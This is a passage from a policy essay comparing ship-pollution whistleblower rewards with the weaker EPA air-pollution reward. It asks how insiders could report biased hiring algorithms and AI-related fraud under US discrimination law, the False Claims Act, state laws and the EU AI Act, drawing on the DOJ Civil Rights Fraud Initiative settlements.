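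Individual awards can still be very large. In 2020, after Pacific Carriers was fined $12 million, one crew member received $1 million, of which the tax authorities withheld $300,000, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Cases under the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships (APPs)*. The record group award came earlier, in the Overseas Shipholding case, which ended in a $37 million penalty and awards of $437,500 to each of twelve crew members.

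These figures show that rewards help prosecutors catch polluters, but not that ships pollute less. In 2007, after almost a decade of prosecutions, a Justice Department lawyer said he was surprised to see new cases nearly every week. John Cruden, a former senior official there, later told the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, that the government was probably seeing only "part of the iceberg". A steady flow of cases could mean that deterrence is weak, or that crews have become more willing to report. It is hard to tell which without an independent measure of how much oil ships dump.

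### Do crews wait for an American port?

Shipping companies complain that rewards encourage crews to let pollution continue. According to Maritime Professional's *Whistleblower Awards* (2012), some informants collect photographs and notes for months, then give them to the Coast Guard when they reach the United States. If they told managers ashore, the company could stop the dumping at once.

The Aquarosa's operator made this argument against Lopez. He had not reported the dumping at any of the 16 ports where the ship called over eight months, or to the company superintendents who visited it four times. In a Texas case, the informant signed a company declaration that he knew of no violations, then gave the Coast Guard hundreds of photographs a few days later. Prosecutors requested $500,000 for him, but the judge awarded $200,000 after the operator objected. Michael Chalos, a defence lawyer,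 complained to the Center for Public Integrity that shipowners who spend heavily on compliance "can't outbid the government".

Prosecutors replied that Lopez had good reason to keep quiet. Junior engineers rarely have contact with managers ashore, who hear about the engine room from the chief engineer. Lopez had no reason to think that the company was unaware of the dumping, or that it would take his word over that of a chief engineer who had worked for it for years. When the ship's lawyers came aboard, they interviewed him with the chief engineer in the room. As for the other ports, the government told Garbis that very few countries had ever prosecuted deliberate violations of MARPOL or had a legal process to protect witnesses.

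A more recent case gives some support to both sides. In 2022 a junior crew member on the tanker Swift Winchester told a company superintendent that engineers were sending oily waste into the sea through the sewage tank. The report led the superintendent to investigate, and the company, V.Ships Norway, dismissed the chief engineer. But under the next chief engineer, the crew hosed down an oily filter on deck and the waste ran overboard. The ship then entered two American ports with a false record book, and a crew member gave the Coast Guard photographs and videos. V.Ships pleaded guilty in August 2025 and received a $2 million fine, according to the US Department of Justice's *Shipping Company Fined $2M for Maritime Pollution Offense*.

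The government's reply explains why Lopez waited, but the reward still gives crew members a reason to wait. The Aquarosa had stopped in the Netherlands before it reached Baltimore, and a report to Dutch inspectors would have earned Lopez an American reward only if American prosecutors had later used it to win a conviction. Waiting can also increase the reward. As prosecutors told Garbis, the amount available depends partly on the number of charges, which tends to rise when a ship has carried false records into several American ports.

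Without the reward, most of these cases would probably never come to light, so abolishing it would be a poor solution. It would be better for judges to reduce awards when an informant had a safe way to report earlier and didn't use it, as the SEC does for unreasonable delay. Garbis considered that possibility and found it did not apply to Lopez.

Companies also worry about false reports. George Chalos, another lawyer who represents shipping companies, asked Raanan how many crew members report out of greed or vindictiveness. Kohn answers that there is no reported case of a court punishing an informant for inaccurate information, but this is weak evidence because prosecutors may drop a bad tip. Inspection is a better answer to the worry. Inspectors can look for the pipe and compare the ship's records, so a crew member would struggle to invent a convincing case.

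### The $10,000 reward for reporting air pollution

Section 113(f) of the Clean Air Act, which Congress added in 1990, allows the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to pay up to $10,000 to someone whose information leads to a criminal conviction or a civil penalty. The cap doesn't rise with the penalty, so if a court fined a refinery $20 million, the informant could receive at most 0.05 percent of that amount.

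The rule EPA proposed in *Regulations Governing Awards Under Section 113(f) of the Clean Air Act* (1994) also left the reward very uncertain. Any payment would be a "gratuity" at the agency's "unfettered discretion", and staff could not promise one in advance. The money would come from the agency's budget, not from the polluter's penalty, so an award would depend partly on how much Congress had provided.

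Another condition would probably have excluded many informants. They would have qualified for a reward only if their reports led to federal enforcement under section 113, but the EPA expected to leave most violations to the states. A worker whose report of serious pollution led only to a state fine would have received nothing.

Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a campaign group, later asked the EPA for its records on how it had used the reward. The agency could find only one document, a provision from a 1996 internal manual. It said it had destroyed nearly all the others in 2012, after keeping them for the required ten years. PEER's *Justice Pushes Whistleblower Bounties as EPA Abandons Them* called the provision a dead letter.

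Because the files are missing, nobody can rule out a few awards in the 1990s. But if the agency had been running an active programme, it should have had newer records not yet due for destruction, so PEER's conclusion is probably right, at least for the years after 2002. Kohn's firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, similarly advises potential informants in *EPA Violations* that there is no specific whistleblower programme for reporting breaches of the agency's rules, though several environmental laws protect workers from retaliation.

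### Warren's proposal for the EPA

Christopher Warren (2015), in *Blowing the Whistle on Environmental Law*, argued that Congress should give the EPA a single reward programme modelled on Dodd-Frank's programmes for securities and commodities. Existing environmental rewards were scattered across statutes that offered different payments and levels of protection. Warren thought these rewards were too uncertain and too small to attract many whistleblowers. He also argued that environmental damage may threaten the country more than financial fraud does, so it deserves at least as strong a programme.

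Guaranteeing informants a percentage of the penalty would fix the worst faults of section 113(f), because they could estimate the reward before taking the risk, and it would grow with the penalty. Factories report many of their own emissions, and PEER complained that the EPA could not check whether those reports were accurate. An insider who knew of a false report could be as useful as Lopez was.

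But a reward based on a percentage of the penalty is small when the penalty is small, however serious the harm. Suppose a chemical plant releases a dangerous gas and pays a $200,000 penalty. At the SEC's rates, the informant would receive $20,000 to $60,000, which may not be enough to risk a career for. If Congress also copied the SEC's rule that penalties must exceed $1 million, the informant would get nothing. Warren's programme would work best for violations that already carry large penalties, and Congress might have to raise some of the smaller penalties or guarantee a minimum award.

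### Why the ship scheme worked better

"The environmental model" could mean either of these schemes, and a legislature that copied the wrong one would gain very little. They differ most obviously in the size of the reward. The Clean Air Act allows at most $10,000, and Lopez received 55 times that. Probably few seafarers would give up their careers for $10,000.

The size of the reward can't explain the whole difference, because the schemes differ in other ways. Prosecutors in ship cases regularly ask judges to pay informants, while the EPA seems to have hardly used its own power to pay them. Ship crews also have unusually good evidence. A photograph of a hose running over the side is easy to understand, and the pipe is often still on board when the inspectors arrive.

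The mandatory record may matter most. If ships did not have to keep an oil record book, prosecutors might have had no pollution offence to charge, even if Lopez had brought the same photographs to Baltimore. Because the book is required, prosecutors can punish a false record when they cannot punish the discharge itself, and they don't have to prove how much damage the oil did.

The fines were also easier to collect. The Coast Guard let the Aquarosa leave Baltimore only after the companies posted a bond and agreed to cover the wages and housing of the crew members who stayed as witnesses. Both companies eventually paid their fines in full.

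The hiring tool has few of these advantages. An engineer can't photograph a rule that takes points off for gaps in employment, and a single rejected application looks much like any other. The nearest equivalent to the sounding log would be a table of how many men and women the tool had selected. If the law required the employer to keep that table and show it to inspectors, an insider could expose a false table without first proving that the tool was unfair.

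## Which algorithmic harms break a law that an insider can report

A ship's crew breaks American law by showing an inspector a false record book, no matter how little oil it dumped. Few automated systems are covered by an offence that clear. Some of the harm they cause is plainly unlawful, some may be unlawful depending on facts that few insiders know, and some is legal almost everywhere.

iTutorGroup, which hired Americans to teach English online, had software that rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, according to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the laws against job discrimination. One applicant exposed the rule by applying again with a later date of birth and getting an interview. In 2023 the company agreed to pay $365,000 to people it had turned away. An engineer who saw that rule in the code would not have needed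 a lawyer to recognise the problem.

A kickback can make harmful software just as clearly unlawful. In 2020 Practice Fusion, which sold patient-records software, settled allegations that a drug company had paid it to show doctors more alerts. According to Phillips & Cohen's *AI Whistleblowers*, the alerts led doctors to prescribe opioids that patients did not medically need. If Practice Fusion had designed the alerts badly without being paid to, patients might have suffered the same harm, but an insider would have had no kickback to report.

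The hiring tool's rule about employment gaps is arguably unlawful, but the employer may be able to justify it. The tool that reads two-column CVs as blank pages is probably lawful, at least under discrimination law. American employers may generally use a poor method to choose staff as long as it does not discriminate, and in most places they may keep it secret.

None of the main federal discrimination laws offers whistleblower rewards, so an insider who reports even a clear violation may earn nothing. Someone at iTutorGroup who reported the age rule to the EEOC would have had protection against retaliation but no share of the $365,000. An insider can earn a reward only if the same conduct also breaks a law that offers one, usually a law against fraud.

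### How a disparate-impact claim proceeds

A woman the hiring tool rejected could sue under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Duke Power had required a high-school diploma and passing test scores. These requirements kept out far more Black workers than white ones, and the company had not shown that either had much to do with the work. Congress wrote the test for these claims into Title VII in 1991.

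The applicant starts by showing a disparity and tying it to a particular practice. The interview figures show the disparity, though she will need a statistician to answer the objection that it arose by chance. Tying it to one practice is difficult when software combines hundreds of features, but the statute allows a court to treat the whole decision process as a single practice if she shows that its parts cannot be separated.

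The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and consistent with "business necessity". It might compare the scores of the salespeople it hired with what they later sold. If those with gaps in employment sold noticeably less, a court would probably allow the rule, even though it denies interviews to more women than men.

The applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's purpose and that the employer refused to adopt it. Suppose the vendor had tried a version without the rule about gaps, and it predicted sales almost as accurately and raised the selection-rate ratio from 0.6 to 0.9. An email in which the employer rejected that version to avoid the cost of switching would be powerful evidence.

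An insider rarely sees enough to know whether anyone has broken the law. The recruiter and the vendor's engineer probably don't have the sales figures needed to judge whether the rule is justified, and the employer may never have compared those figures with the scores.

Courts are still deciding who is liable when a vendor's software screens job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday after applying for more than 100 jobs through its platform and getting none. In July 2024 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she let applicants aged 40 and over join a nationwide claim that Workday's recommendations had a disparate impact on older people. Workday denies that its software discriminates. An insider's evidence could help Mobley, but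 his suit is private, so the insider could not claim a share of any recovery as a relator.

### The 2025 order against disparate-impact enforcement

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order directed agencies to give such cases low priority and to review their existing investigations and lawsuits. Its main argument is that employers who fear lawsuits over unequal results will choose people by race to even out the results, which is itself discrimination.

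That is a serious argument, and the cases against federal contractors described below rest on a version of it. But the order also removes federal support for the legal theory that best fits software like the hiring tool, since a law limited to intentional discrimination will usually not cover unintended bias.

Federal agencies have largely followed the order. In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact in lending. The EEOC decided that by the end of that September it would close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its civil-rights rules for organisations that receive its funding. The CFPB had asked engineers in 2021 to report biased lending algorithms. In November 2025 it proposed to declare that the federal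 law on equal access to credit does not cover disparate impact.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so Title VII still contains the 1991 test, rejected applicants can still sue, and states can still enforce their own laws. But a reward program needs an agency that will act on tips. An engineer with proof of an unjustified disparity but no evidence of intent would now be reporting a kind of case that the EEOC has chosen not to pursue.

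### Duties written for automated systems

Several governments have given employers and software companies specific duties, so an insider who reports a breach may not have to argue about business necessity. For example, if a law requires an audit and nobody carried one out, the law has clearly been broken.

New York City has enforced a law on automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer that uses one to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of selection rates and ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and tell candidates about the tool. The law does not prohibit employers from using a tool with a poor ratio.

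Compliance has been weak. Lucas Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found audit reports from 18 of them. This may be partly because the law covers only tools that replace human judgement or strongly influence it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer with no posted report has broken the law or thinks the law does not apply.

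The city has also made little effort to find out. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had received only two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible ones at the same companies. A recruiter who knows how heavily her employer relies on automated scores could settle many of these doubts, but the law offers her no reward for doing so.

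Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating in hiring, promotion and similar decisions, or to use ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected trait. Employers must also tell workers when they use AI for these decisions. The ZIP code rule is unusually helpful to insiders because an engineer can see whether a model uses ZIP codes, though someone would still have to show that they stood in for race.

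In California, rules in force since October 2025 confirm that the state's employment discrimination law covers automated decisions and require employers to keep the related data for four years. Separate privacy rules require many businesses to assess the risks of using automated technology for important decisions, including hiring. These businesses must start reporting on those assessments to the state's privacy agency by April 2028, and an executive must certify the information under penalty of perjury.

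Colorado had gone furthest with its 2024 AI Act, which would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The legislature postponed the act to 30 June 2026, and less than two months before that date Governor Jared Polis signed a bill to repeal and replace it (Byte Back, 2026). The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and instead requires notices to consumers, record-keeping and human review (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*).

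The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 if the state's attorney general finishes the necessary rules in time. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) links the retreat to federal pressure, including President Trump's order that the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

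The new law's liability rules would help with the hiring tool. Lowenstein Sandler notes that developers and deployers can each be liable for discrimination according to their share of the fault, and that neither can use a contract to avoid liability for its own violations. The vendor could no longer use its contract to make the employer pay the whole cost of a rule that the vendor's engineers wrote.

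The European Union's AI Act is the broadest of these laws. It treats software that analyses CVs or assesses loan applications as "high-risk". The developer must examine its training data for possible bias, write technical documentation, build the system so that it logs its own operation, and sign a declaration that it meets the Act's requirements. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. According to Cooley, that regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products.

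The amendment also gives companies a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A company cannot easily check whether its tool disadvantages an ethnic minority if it is not allowed to record people's ethnicity.

### Which of these records could be false?

New York's audit summary comes closest to the oil record book, because the employer has to publish it and an investigator could check its numbers against the applications. If the employer using the hiring tool reported a ratio of 0.9, the recruiter's interview list would show that the figure was wrong. But an employer can currently avoid the risk of publishing a false summary by publishing none, usually without consequences. A ship can't avoid the risk this way, because inspectors expect to see its oil record book.

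California's perjury declaration is also promising, because it makes a named executive answerable for what the business tells the state. The employment data that California requires companies to keep may be excellent evidence, but it stays in the company's files, and an employer that keeps an honest record of a biased tool has not lied to anyone. The same may be true of many records under Colorado's new law. Illinois requires a notice, which an employer could omit or word misleadingly, but the notice will seldom contain a number that an insider could contradict.

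European regulators will be able to demand a high-risk system's documentation, and the AI Act provides fines for giving authorities misleading information. An insider could then report a false document without proving discrimination, much as Salvador Lopez could expose a false log without proving damage to the sea. But investigators can check an engineer's entry about a tank against the tank, while much of a developer's file will consist of its own opinions about risk, which a company can word too vaguely for anyone to call false. The duties also do not yet apply, and the Act offers no reward to insiders who report violations.

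### False claims about AI to investors and government buyers

A company that lies about its software may commit fraud even if the software itself breaks no rule. Reporting such fraud is the most direct way for an insider in the United States to get a reward.

The SEC has brought several cases over "AI washing", which means exaggerating or inventing a company's use of AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, settled charges of making false claims about their use of AI. In April 2025 the agency sued Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate. According to the SEC, he raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were completing them by hand. Anyone who managed those workers would have known that the claim was false.

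None of these cases was about harm to the people an algorithm judged. The same law could apply to such a case if the company had made a false statement about the harm to investors. Suppose the hiring tool's vendor sells shares and tells investors that tests found no bias, but its engineers have a report showing the ratio of 0.6. An engineer could send the SEC the report and the statement to investors without having to prove that the tool violated Title VII.

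She would still face difficulties. The claim has to matter to investors, and a sentence about fairness in a long annual report may not. The sanctions may fall short of the SEC's $1 million threshold. The two advisers, for example, paid $400,000 between them. The SEC may also be reluctant to pursue the case. It set up a unit that covers AI fraud in February 2025, but Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) found that the agency had charged only one AI-related fraud case under its current chairman, Paul Atkins, by the end of March 2026. A vendor can also avoid this liability altogether by not mentioning bias to its investors.

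A vendor may violate the False Claims Act if it sells a federal agency a hiring tool under a contract that requires bias testing, then bills for the tool after falsely certifying that it ran the tests. Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, argues that biased AI could also breach important terms of government contracts. Claire Sylvia, a partner at the firm, predicted that many AI cases under the Act would resemble existing technology cases, in which a company misrepresents what its product can do (Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, *KKC Tech Analyst Highlights Urgent Gaps in AI Regulation and Whistleblower Law*, 2025).

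Katyal observes that developers may innocently miss signs of discrimination in their data, and the Act does not punish honest mistakes. A vendor that tested carefully, found no discrimination and said so would not be liable if it turned out to be wrong, but it would face much greater legal risk if it said it had tested when it had not.

### The Civil Rights Fraud Initiative

The Justice Department is using the False Claims Act, including its whistleblower rewards, against alleged discrimination. The cases concern diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes rather than software, but they are the most direct recent example of what happens when a government attaches rewards to discrimination law.

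Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, announced the policy in a memo of 19 May 2025, *Civil Rights Fraud Initiative* (Blanche, 2025). He reasoned that organisations that take federal money certify that they obey civil-rights law, so if they knowingly discriminate, the certification is false and the Act applies. His examples were universities that tolerate antisemitism, universities that let transgender women compete in women's sports (which he described as requiring women to compete against men), and contractors whose DEI programmes assign benefits by race.

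Blanche put the department's fraud and civil-rights lawyers jointly in charge and had each of the 93 US attorneys' offices assign a prosecutor to help. He acknowledged that the department could not find every violation by itself, and his memo "strongly encourages" private people to bring qui tam suits.

The first settlement came in April 2026, when IBM agreed to pay $17,077,043. The government alleged that IBM had tied bonuses to demographic targets and altered interview criteria based on race or sex, according to Bloomberg Government's *IBM to Pay $17 Million to Settle DOJ’s DEI False Claim Probe* (2026). IBM received credit for cooperating and for ending or changing the programmes.

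Deloitte settled next, in August, for $21.5 million. The government alleged that the firm had set workforce goals by race and sex, sent business units monthly summaries that marked their progress in green, yellow or red, and judged some senior staff partly by how much they helped meet the goals. The relator was the American Alliance for Equal Rights, a group that campaigns against racial preferences. According to O'Melveny's *DOJ's Second Civil Rights Fraud Initiative Settlement* (2026), the group received $4.3 million, or 20 per cent. It also received 20 per cent of a related $1.2 million settlement with Indiana.

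In September Accenture agreed to pay $25 million over similar allegations about its federal contracting business, including monthly colour-coded reports and a training programme reserved for employees of certain races. About $11.6 million of that was restitution, according to *Accenture Settles DOJ DEI Case For $25M, Denies Wrongdoing* (Millward, 2026).

The Lockheed Martin case, settled in November, is the closest of the four to an insider's report about a decision system. In 2021 Lockheed introduced a programme that gave the top 20 per cent of its employees a pay rise and chances of promotion. Managers nominated people, and the company ran each list through a statistical analysis that "flagged" unusual proportions by race and sex. Under the company's written procedure, managers were then supposed to review whether they had chosen on merit, but the Justice Department alleged that staff pressed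 them to add or remove particular people by race until the flags went away.

Tim Booher, a vice president, resigned over this in May 2023, described his concerns to EEOC commissioner Andrea Lucas in July 2024, and sued in October 2025. Lockheed agreed to pay the government $22 million, and the government is paying Booher $4.4 million of it. More than 1,000 employees will share another $7.5 million through a separate settlement with the EEOC, which Lucas now chairs, according to *Lockheed Martin to pay $29.5 million to settle federal claims* (Olson, 2026).

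The four companies have agreed to pay about $85.6 million under the False Claims Act, and the two relators' federal awards total $8.7 million. All four companies denied the allegations. No court has yet ruled on the government's theory in any of these cases.

### For and against the Initiative

Officials defend the Initiative as an ordinary use of the Act. In the Justice Department's *Deloitte Agrees to Pay $21.5M to Resolve Alleged Employment Discrimination Violations* (2026), Brett Shumate, head of its Civil Division, argued that a contractor that misrepresents its compliance to win federal money has broken the conditions for receiving it. Lucas stressed that Title VII protects every worker from racial discrimination, even when the employer calls the discrimination a diversity measure. She is right about the law, and there is nothing odd about rewarding someone who reveals that a company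 chose staff by race.

Civil-rights advocates reply that many of these programmes help correct long-standing disadvantages for women and minorities. Lawyers who advise companies object on different grounds. Baker McKenzie (2026) calls this use of the Act "novel" because it penalises policies the government used to endorse, and Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes an administration using the Act to pursue its policy and political goals.

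The earlier endorsement is also a legal problem for the government. A false statement can create liability under the False Claims Act only if it is material, meaning roughly that it could influence the decision to pay. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that the government's regular payment despite knowing of a violation is strong evidence that the violation is not material. A contractor could argue that agencies knew about its diversity goals for years and kept paying. Sidley's *DOJ Announces Second Settlement Resolving FCA Allegations Based on Employment Discrimination* therefore questions whether the government or the relator could have proved materiality against Deloitte.

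To strengthen the government's position in future contracts, a January 2025 executive order requires agencies to make contractors agree that compliance with anti-discrimination law is material to payment. That clause would help a relator suing over a biased hiring tool as much as one suing over a diversity target, if the tool's use was unlawful and the contractor knew it.

O'Melveny's lawyers ask how anyone should calculate damages when the government received the services it paid for. One answer in the Deloitte case was that the firm had charged the government for some costs of the programmes at issue. A relator could perhaps make the same argument if a contractor billed the government for hiring software it knew was discriminatory. But the licence may cost very little compared with the harm the software does.

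### What the Initiative means for biased software

The Initiative shows that a government can attach rewards to discrimination law without passing a new statute, and that the rewards can be large. An insider is not always necessary, since the Deloitte relator was an outside organisation. But the method applies only to companies and institutions that take federal money, and all four settlements involved allegations that people had deliberately considered race or sex. The monthly summaries and nomination lists recorded what the companies were trying to do, whereas a rule that a system learned from old job applications leaves no such record of intent.

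An earlier case against Accenture's federal business looks more like the hiring tool example. In 2018 the company paid $149,000 to settle Labor Department allegations that an aptitude test for junior software engineers disadvantaged Black, Asian and Hispanic applicants, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accenture Federal Services Settles Hiring Bias Allegations* (2018). The $25 million of 2026 is about 168 times as much, though the comparison is rough because the earlier case concerned a single test for one type of job and did not involve the False Claims Act's triple damages. Still, a relator's 20 per cent of $149,000 would have been less than $30,000, and in January 2025 Trump revoked the presidential order under which the Labor Department policed contractors' hiring.

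The settlements may also make evidence of algorithmic bias harder to find. To discover that a tool selects too few women, somebody has to count how many it selects. The government accused Lockheed of what its staff did after the count, and did not argue that counting itself is illegal. But its allegations against Deloitte and Accenture prominently featured their monthly reports on race and sex. A cautious company might stop producing such figures, and its insiders would then have nothing to report. The government could reduce this risk by stating clearly that a company may measure disparities and remove an unjustified rule that causes them, as long as it does not choose individuals by race or sex.

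The larger weakness is that the government decides which kinds of discrimination it will reward people for reporting. A relator could argue that a contractor certified its compliance with Title VII while knowing that its hiring tool had an unlawful disparate impact. But she would be seeking help from a Justice Department under orders to abandon the disparate-impact theory, and the department might get her suit dismissed, as it did Jackson's. Despite Blanche's invitation to file whistleblower cases, the department has recently encouraged its prosecutors to seek more dismissals of them, according to Claims Journal's *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed* (2026).

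Enforcement priorities change with every administration, and a later one might welcome disparate-impact suits and lose interest in diversity targets. Booher took his concerns to Lucas in July 2024, and the government settled his case only after Trump had made her the EEOC's chair. An insider deciding whether to risk her career cannot count on such timing. She would be safer with evidence that a vendor falsely assured a federal agency that it had tested its software for bias, because officials of either party would find it awkward to defend paying for tests the vendor never ran.

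## What insiders know and what they may disclose

To report that a vendor lied about testing its software for bias, an insider has to know both what the vendor promised and what its engineers did. In a small company, one person may know both. In a larger one, the promise may be in a contract that the engineers never read, and the salesperson who negotiated it may believe that the tests took place.

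The usual argument for whistleblowing is that insiders can reveal what an organisation knows and the public cannot see, a gap that lawyers and economists call information asymmetry. A company knows how its hiring tool ranks people, applicants and regulators don't, and an employee can tell them. This works if somebody inside knows enough to recognise the harm.

Knowledge about an automated system is often also divided within an organisation, or between the organisations that build and use the system. The developer may never learn which applicants its model rejected, while the deployer often can't examine the model. Within each company, engineers, lawyers and managers know different things. A reward may persuade an insider to disclose what she knows, but it won't help if she has only a fragment and doesn't realise that it matters.

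### Who could report what about the hiring tool

The hiring tool chose 125 men and 75 women for interview from 1,000 of each, and it took points off for gaps in employment. Several people could tell an agency something true about it:

- An engineer at the vendor could report the rule about gaps. She could also explain that the training data contained past job offers but no sales figures.
- A tester at the vendor, if it employed one, could report the selection-rate ratio in its own trials, which might not match the ratio among this employer's applicants.
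- A salesperson at the vendor could report what the company told customers about fairness, but perhaps not whether it was true.
- A recruiter at the employer could report the 125 and the 75. She has no idea what caused the difference.
- A sales manager at the employer could report how much each new salesperson went on to sell, but he has never seen their scores.
- The manager who bought the software could report whether the vendor offered a version without the rule, and why the employer turned it down.
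- A lawyer at either company may have read about several of these facts in one memo, but lawyers owe their clients confidentiality and may reveal such things only in narrow circumstances.

An agency would need several of these reports to prove an unjustified disparate impact. The recruiter's figures are the best starting point, because a ratio of 0.6 would give the agency reason to investigate. But if the employer answered that the women had less sales experience, the recruiter couldn't show that the rule about gaps caused the disparity. The engineer could, but she works for another company and doesn't know that anyone has asked.

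Disputes between developers and deployers can make this worse. Katyal describes one involving Palantir, whose software helped New York's police find connections between crimes and people. When the police decided to switch suppliers, Palantir refused to give them a readable version of the data. A police analyst who suspected a mistake in the software's results would have struggled to show where it came from, even with her department's support.

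The second asymmetry is smaller where one company both builds and runs a system. A bank that writes its own lending model also has the list of rejected applicants and the record of who repaid, and a single data scientist may be able to see all three. A reward programme for algorithmic harms would probably get its best tips from companies like this and weaker ones about software that one firm sells to hundreds of others, even though a mistake in such software can affect far more people.

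### Why insiders recognise a fraud more easily

The accountant who found $40 million of invented sales had a much simpler task. A junior bookkeeper may have entered the figures in good faith, but whoever told a colleague to backdate the contracts knew that the dates were false. Fraud requires someone who knows the truth or deliberately avoids learning it, and that person usually needs help, whereas a tool can be biased without any such person or helpers.

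Beri and Baker studied 30 well-known whistleblowers and found that at least 90 per cent had what they call complete knowledge of the wrongdoing, meaning that they understood its general scope and nature, such as that a company was committing mass fraud, but not necessarily every figure. Between 20 and 33 per cent had taken part in the wrongdoing. Of those who worked for the organisation at fault, about four in five were mid-level employees or executives, who tend to see more of a business than junior staff do.

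The 90 per cent figure is probably too high for whistleblowers in general. Beri and Baker drew their cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, and people who noticed only a fragment of the wrongdoing are unlikely to have become notable. But the figure suggests that successful whistleblowers usually understand the wrongdoing they see, which neither the recruiter nor the engineer does alone.

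Companies can also use software to deceive, which resembles fraud. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to perform differently during emissions tests than on the road. Whoever designed that feature knew its purpose, as did whoever told iTutorGroup's programmers to reject older applicants. A reward might have persuaded either of them to report it.

Katyal's account of STRmix, a program for analysing DNA evidence, is closer to the harder cases. An error in the program understated, in certain circumstances, the probability that a sample matched a defendant. The faulty instruction ran so rarely that even the developer had difficulty detecting it, and Katyal believes the error would never have been found if the source code had remained secret. Insiders apparently didn't know about the error, so offering them a reward would have achieved little, and outsiders needed access to the code to find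 it.

At least two thirds of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but someone who works with a biased tool may never have a moment of discovery. The recruiter sees an interview list that skews slightly male each week, and she might learn how unequal the results are only if someone adds up a whole year of them.

### What scholars expect from technology insiders

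Katyal's case for whistleblowers begins with the obstacles outsiders face. Companies mostly protect their algorithms as trade secrets, because courts have made software patents hard to defend and copyright covers only the exact wording of the code. A company can claim trade secrecy for code that doesn't qualify, since nobody can check the claim without seeing the code.

Researchers who test a system from outside may also face legal risks. Four who wanted to use fake profiles to test job and property websites for discrimination went to court because they feared prosecution under the federal anti-hacking law. In 2018 a judge found that the law did not cover most of what they planned, but that creating the fake accounts could still violate it.

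An employee can already see the code, and Katyal argues that the employee can lawfully show it to an official or a lawyer without making it public. The code stays secret from competitors, and the official gets help from someone who understands the system. Katyal also expects companies to look harder for discrimination if any employee might report it, even where the legal penalty is uncertain.

This addresses secrecy well, but divided knowledge less well. Katyal imagines an employee at a large technology company who notices that an algorithm could have a disparate impact. But the hiring tool's vendor may have no employee in a position to notice this. Katyal quotes the researcher Christian Sandvig, one of the four who went to court, who points out that discrimination can arise from the combination of an algorithm and a particular set of data. In that case, an engineer who hands over the code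 discloses only part of the cause.

Deterrence is also less certain than it is for fraud. Berger and Lee found that accounting fraud fell after the SEC's rewards began, and the managers who stopped presumably knew what they had been doing. A vendor can't decide to stop using a discriminatory rule that it hasn't noticed. Fear of whistleblowers could lead it to search for such rules, or to avoid tests whose results an employee might report. Katyal concedes that companies might show their algorithms only to their most loyal staff, which would leave even fewer people able to connect a rule with its effects.

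Other writers put more weight on expertise. In *Silicon Sentinels* (2025), Jason Green-Lowe, Florence Fehrenbach and Mark Reddish proposed whistleblower protection as a way to manage information asymmetry and AI risk. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, cite that article for the point that outsiders rarely understand either the technology or the culture of the companies that make it, and conclude that employees can detect risks much better than regulators can. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, argue that often only the people who helped create a model can identify its risks.

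That argument is convincing for the dangers these writers mainly have in mind. If a safety team finds that a new model can plan a devastating cyberattack, it understands the danger before outsiders do and before anyone is harmed. But the risk of a biased hiring tool depends on who applies, how the employer uses the scores and whether the scores predict sales. The engineers may understand the model better than anyone and still know less about the harm than a recruiter who can see the hiring results.

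Ganz and Koch also overstate the effect of legal protection when they write that whistleblower protections uncover 40 per cent of fraud in other industries, against 16.5 per cent for internal audits. They take the figures from Katyal, who presents the 40 per cent as the share of frauds uncovered by employees' tips. That share doesn't show how many of those employees would have kept quiet without legal protection. It may also be too high, because employees supplied only some of the tips behind the similar figure in the fraud examiners' 2026 study.

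Beri and Baker knew of only one other paper on designing whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which they describe as more theoretical than their own. They prefer case studies because the best policy depends on why people report, which theory alone can't settle. But their cases have the same gap for biased systems, because all 30 people had already concluded that something was wrong. The sample can show why they reported, but not how often insiders fail to notice anything to report.

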